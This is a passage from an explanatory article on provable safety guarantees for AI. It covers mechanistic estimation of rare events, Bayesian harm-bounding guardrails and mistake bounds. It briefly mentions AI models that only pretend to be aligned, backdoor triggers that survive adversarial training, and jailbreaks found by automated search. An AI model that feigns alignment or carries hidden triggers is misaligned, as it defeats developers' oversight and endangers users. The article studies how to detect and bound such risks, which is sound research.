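The method describes the activity in each layer by its *cumulants*. The first two orders are the averages and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. The method calculates each layer's cumulants, up to some maximum order K, from those of the previous layer. In a network of width n, the mean squared error is on the order of 1/n^K, so it shrinks as the network gets wider.

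For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, they prove that the best version of the method needs about n times fewer operations than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but in experiments the method also worked with ReLU, the function in the example above.

At width 256, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Efficiency here is measured in arithmetic operations, and in running time the unoptimized code was often slower than sampling.

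The result for rare events is more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability of exceeding it. The computation used for the mechanistic estimates would otherwise allow 5,695 samples, which are nearly useless for estimating probabilities well below one in 5,695. The mechanistic estimates had a typical relative error of under 30 percent at probabilities 100 times lower, about one in 570,000, and outperformed the other methods down to nearly one in 57 million.

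The estimates are also differentiable, so researchers can use them in training, as Wu and Hilton hoped to do with theirs. In a first test, using the estimates to train a small network to copy another was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that good estimates for leading models could expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, even if it behaves well on every training input.

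#### From random networks to trained ones

A random network hasn't learned anything, so it has no hidden rules to find. The theorem also bounds only the average error over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can matter a great deal, and the current methods would miss them. The networks with four hidden layers in these experiments have about 330,000 weights, while LLaMA2-7B has more than 20,000 times as many.

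The Alignment Research Center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimate at each training step, using some form of advice about which departures from randomness have become important. The advice might describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. Such a description would also compress the model. The researchers don't think the idea works exactly as stated.

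This plan is based on a conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always match sampling, given the right explanation of the model. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* compares an explanation to knowing the first digit of a combination lock, which reduces the number of combinations to try by a factor of ten. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, including counting solutions to logical formulas. These results broaden the evidence, but they still concern random instances.

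Wu and colleagues add that the estimator may need a record of how training or an adversary selected the weights, which is sensible given the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. But the method also requires an exact mathematical description of the inputs and of the dangerous event, and nobody has one for a language model's conversations or for the catastrophes it might cause.

AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC on estimates for random networks, calls the extension to trained networks "remarkably hard". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) writes that ARC's plan depends on two bets. He considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. If the approach fails,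 he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

### A limit on harm in each situation

All the bounds on average loss require deployment to resemble a sample. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes calculating an upper bound on the probability of harm before each action, using everything observed so far. A guardrail would block the action if the bound is too high.

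The analysis starts with a countable set of hypotheses about how the world works. Each hypothesis τ assigns probabilities to observations and to harm from a proposed action. One hypothesis, τ*, is true, but nobody knows which. Bayes' rule turns the prior P(τ) into a posterior P(τ | D) given data D.

The true hypothesis can be unlucky, but it is unlikely ever to lose nearly all of its probability. To see why, write the reciprocal of its posterior as

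$$\frac{1}{P(\tau^*\mid D)}=\sum_\tau\frac{P(\tau)}{P(\tau^*)}\cdot\frac{P_\tau(D)}{P_{\tau^*}(D)}$$

If τ* generates the data, each ratio of likelihoods has an expected value of at most 1, so the sum has an expected value of at most 1/P(τ*). By Ville's inequality, a form of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once, the probability that the sum ever exceeds 1/(δP(τ*)) is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of τ* never falls below δP(τ*).

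This gives a simple form of their result. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every point in time and for every proposed action a,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\tau^*}(\text{harm}\mid a,D)\;\le\;\max_{\tau:\,P(\tau\mid D)\,\ge\,\delta P(\tau^*)}\Pr\nolimits_{\tau}(\text{harm}\mid a,D)$$

The right-hand side of the inequality is the prediction of the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible. The observations don't have to be independent, and the situation can be completely new. If the guardrail blocks every action whose limit on the probability of harm is above 10⁻¹¹, a billion permitted actions cause at most 0.01 harmful events on average, provided the inequality holds throughout.

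This limit depends on the true hypothesis having some prior weight. If no hypothesis in the set is true, all the plausible ones could wrongly predict safety. Even if the set contains the true hypothesis, nobody knows its prior weight, P(τ*), so the developer has to guess a threshold for plausibility. Too high a threshold can exclude the true hypothesis and invalidate the limit.

With a low threshold, the guardrail blocks too much and could forbid almost any new action. Suppose the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe and has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With δ = 0.05, a hypothesis counts as plausible if its posterior is above about 4×10⁻³². Consider a second hypothesis that matches the truth except that the proposed action causes a disaster. If nobody has tried the action, the data can't distinguish the two. Even when the true hypothesis has nearly all the posterior probability, the pessimistic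 one stays plausible as long as the added disaster takes fewer than about 104 bits to describe.

A developer could reply that too much caution is better than too little when a single failure is intolerable. The threshold can also rise if there is good evidence about which hypotheses deserve more prior weight. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues show that under suitable conditions the true hypothesis eventually dominates the posterior, which allows a less cautious limit. However, this result doesn't help with an action whose consequences never appear in the data.

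Computation is another obstacle, because finding the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis means searching an enormous set. If a neural network does the search, a separate guarantee must cover its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails of this kind on a small simulated bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown results. Someone also has to define harm within each hypothesis, so the problem of correct labels remains.

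### Counting mistakes instead of averaging them

Learning theorists can avoid assumptions about the distribution by counting a learner's mistakes on the worst possible sequence of inputs. At each step, the learner sees an input, predicts yes or no, and then finds out the right answer. An adversary may choose the inputs, but one function from a known class has to fit all the answers.

The *Littlestone dimension* of a class of functions is the lowest limit that a learner can guarantee on its number of mistakes. It is defined using a tree of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. The dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree in which each path of answers matches some function in the class. A tree of depth d has 2^d paths, each requiring a different function, so a class of N functions has a dimension of at most log₂ N.

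Suppose exactly one of a million possible prompts should trigger an alarm. There are a million candidate functions, but the dimension is only 1. A learner can predict "no alarm" until it is wrong, at which point it knows which prompt triggers the alarm, so it makes at most one mistake. This bound holds for any sequence of prompts, however long, so distribution shift cannot invalidate it. But it still allows one missed alarm, which is too many if a miss is catastrophic.

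Some recent PAC-Bayes work uses "worst-case" in a different sense. It proves bounds for data-dependent sets of models, such as all the networks that gradient descent visits in one training run. These bounds cover the worst model in the set, but each model's loss is still an average over inputs, so they do not protect against a rare dangerous input.

#### Does a hard calculation make alignment unpredictable?

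In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) apply mistake bounds to language models. They treat each possible response as a function that determines which tokens belong to it, and the safe responses to forbidden requests as a class of such functions. A model makes a mistake when it departs from the safest response. The best mistake bound for the model is then the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses.

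In 2017, Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein proved that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension of every class to within a constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that people without full access to the safe responses can't predict how many mistakes a model will make. They see this as an advantage because attackers can't predict it either. They call this *safety symmetry* and argue that developers should keep the safe responses private.

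The hardness result doesn't support that conclusion, because it only rules out a fast method that works for every class. Many classes are easy, including the one with a single alarm. Spelda and Stritecky show how to construct a hard class of safe responses by following the 2017 proof, but they don't show that safety training produces such a class.

A developer also needs only an upper limit on the dimension, rather than a close approximation, and can get one by counting. If a class contains a million safe responses, its dimension is at most 19. Even from the exact dimension, a developer could infer little about a particular model, which may make far fewer mistakes on typical requests than an adversary could force, or more if it learns badly. Developers can estimate the model's actual failure rate by testing, within the limits that sample size imposes.

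The single-alarm class also shows that a dimension can be easy to calculate when prediction is hard. Its dimension is trivial to calculate, yet finding the prompt by trial and error could take nearly a million attempts. Spelda and Stritecky suggest that inapproximability might explain why some planted triggers survive adversarial training, but the ordinary difficulty of searching a huge set of prompts explains this just as well. An attacker needs only one harmful response, and people already find jailbreaks by automated search without calculating the dimension.

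Their experiments don't test the claim either. They gave GPT-4o a question whose preferred answer was a particular 13-token sentence, and took 13 as the mistake bound. When given the source paper, the model began its answer with that sentence, and they counted the prediction of at least 13 mistakes as correct. But 13 is the length of the answer. A class that contains only one known answer has dimension zero, and a dimension of 13 requires at least 8,192 different functions.

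Spelda and Stritecky claim only that alignment *can* become unpredictable in this way, and they acknowledge that knowing the safe answer can restore predictability. The hardness result implies only that no fast general-purpose method can calculate tight mistake bounds for arbitrary classes, so any useful method has to exploit the structure of the particular class.

### A theorem that would be enough

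A sufficient theorem would have to cover a whole deployment, including how users and the system respond to each other. Let ĥ be the complete system the developer deploys, with its tools and safeguards, and let N be the number of actions it will take. Let 𝒬 be a set of possible deployments. Each deployment Q is a rule that determines what the system encounters next, given everything that has happened so far. Q can therefore account for users who keep rephrasing a failed request and files that the system itself has changed.

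With probability at least 1 − δ over the randomness in training and certification, the theorem would have to establish that

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\Pr\nolimits_{Q,\hat h}\big[\text{at least one of the }N\text{ actions is catastrophic}\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

The total risk is then at most δ + ε, so both must be acceptably small. A δ of 0.05 is common in learning theory but far too high here. One way to prove the inequality is to show that the next action is catastrophic with probability at most ε/N after every possible history. For ε = 0.01 and N = 1 billion actions, that limit is 10⁻¹¹ per action.

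The theorem would support a safety case only if the developer could also show that 𝒬 includes the real deployment and that the definition of "catastrophic" covers what people want to prevent. 𝒬 also has to exclude worlds in which every action leads to disaster. If the proof assumes something about training or the world, the developer needs evidence for that assumption that doesn't come from average performance.

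The table compares existing results with this inequality.

| Approach | What the result limits | Largest case so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Average loss of an idealized learner | No guarantee for a real network, but measurements on small language models and image classifiers | A limit for one trained network |
| PAC-Bayes bound for Boolean functions | Average loss on bit strings | Non-vacuous for 20 bits and ten terms | Rare inputs and realistic tasks |
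| Compact proofs | Errors over all possible inputs | Transformers with one attention layer | Useful proofs for larger models |
| Mechanistic estimates | Average error of the estimate over random networks | Better than sampling at width 256 with four hidden layers | Trained networks and an upper limit |
| Bayesian harm bounds | Probability of harm from each action | A simulated bandit problem | A prior that contains the truth, and a feasible search |
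| Mistake bounds | Total mistakes on any sequence | Classes of known functions | A guarantee against the first mistake |

The Bayesian harm bounds come closest to the required form, because they cover every action and allow the situation to depend on what came before. However, they rely on an assumption about the prior that a developer can't check by collecting more data of the same kind. Compact proofs don't need that assumption, since a model's inputs are sequences of tokens and one can in principle reason about all of them. But a sequence of tokens doesn't determine what an action does in the world, so a developer who used compact proofs would still need a hypothesis about the action's consequences, which might be wrong.
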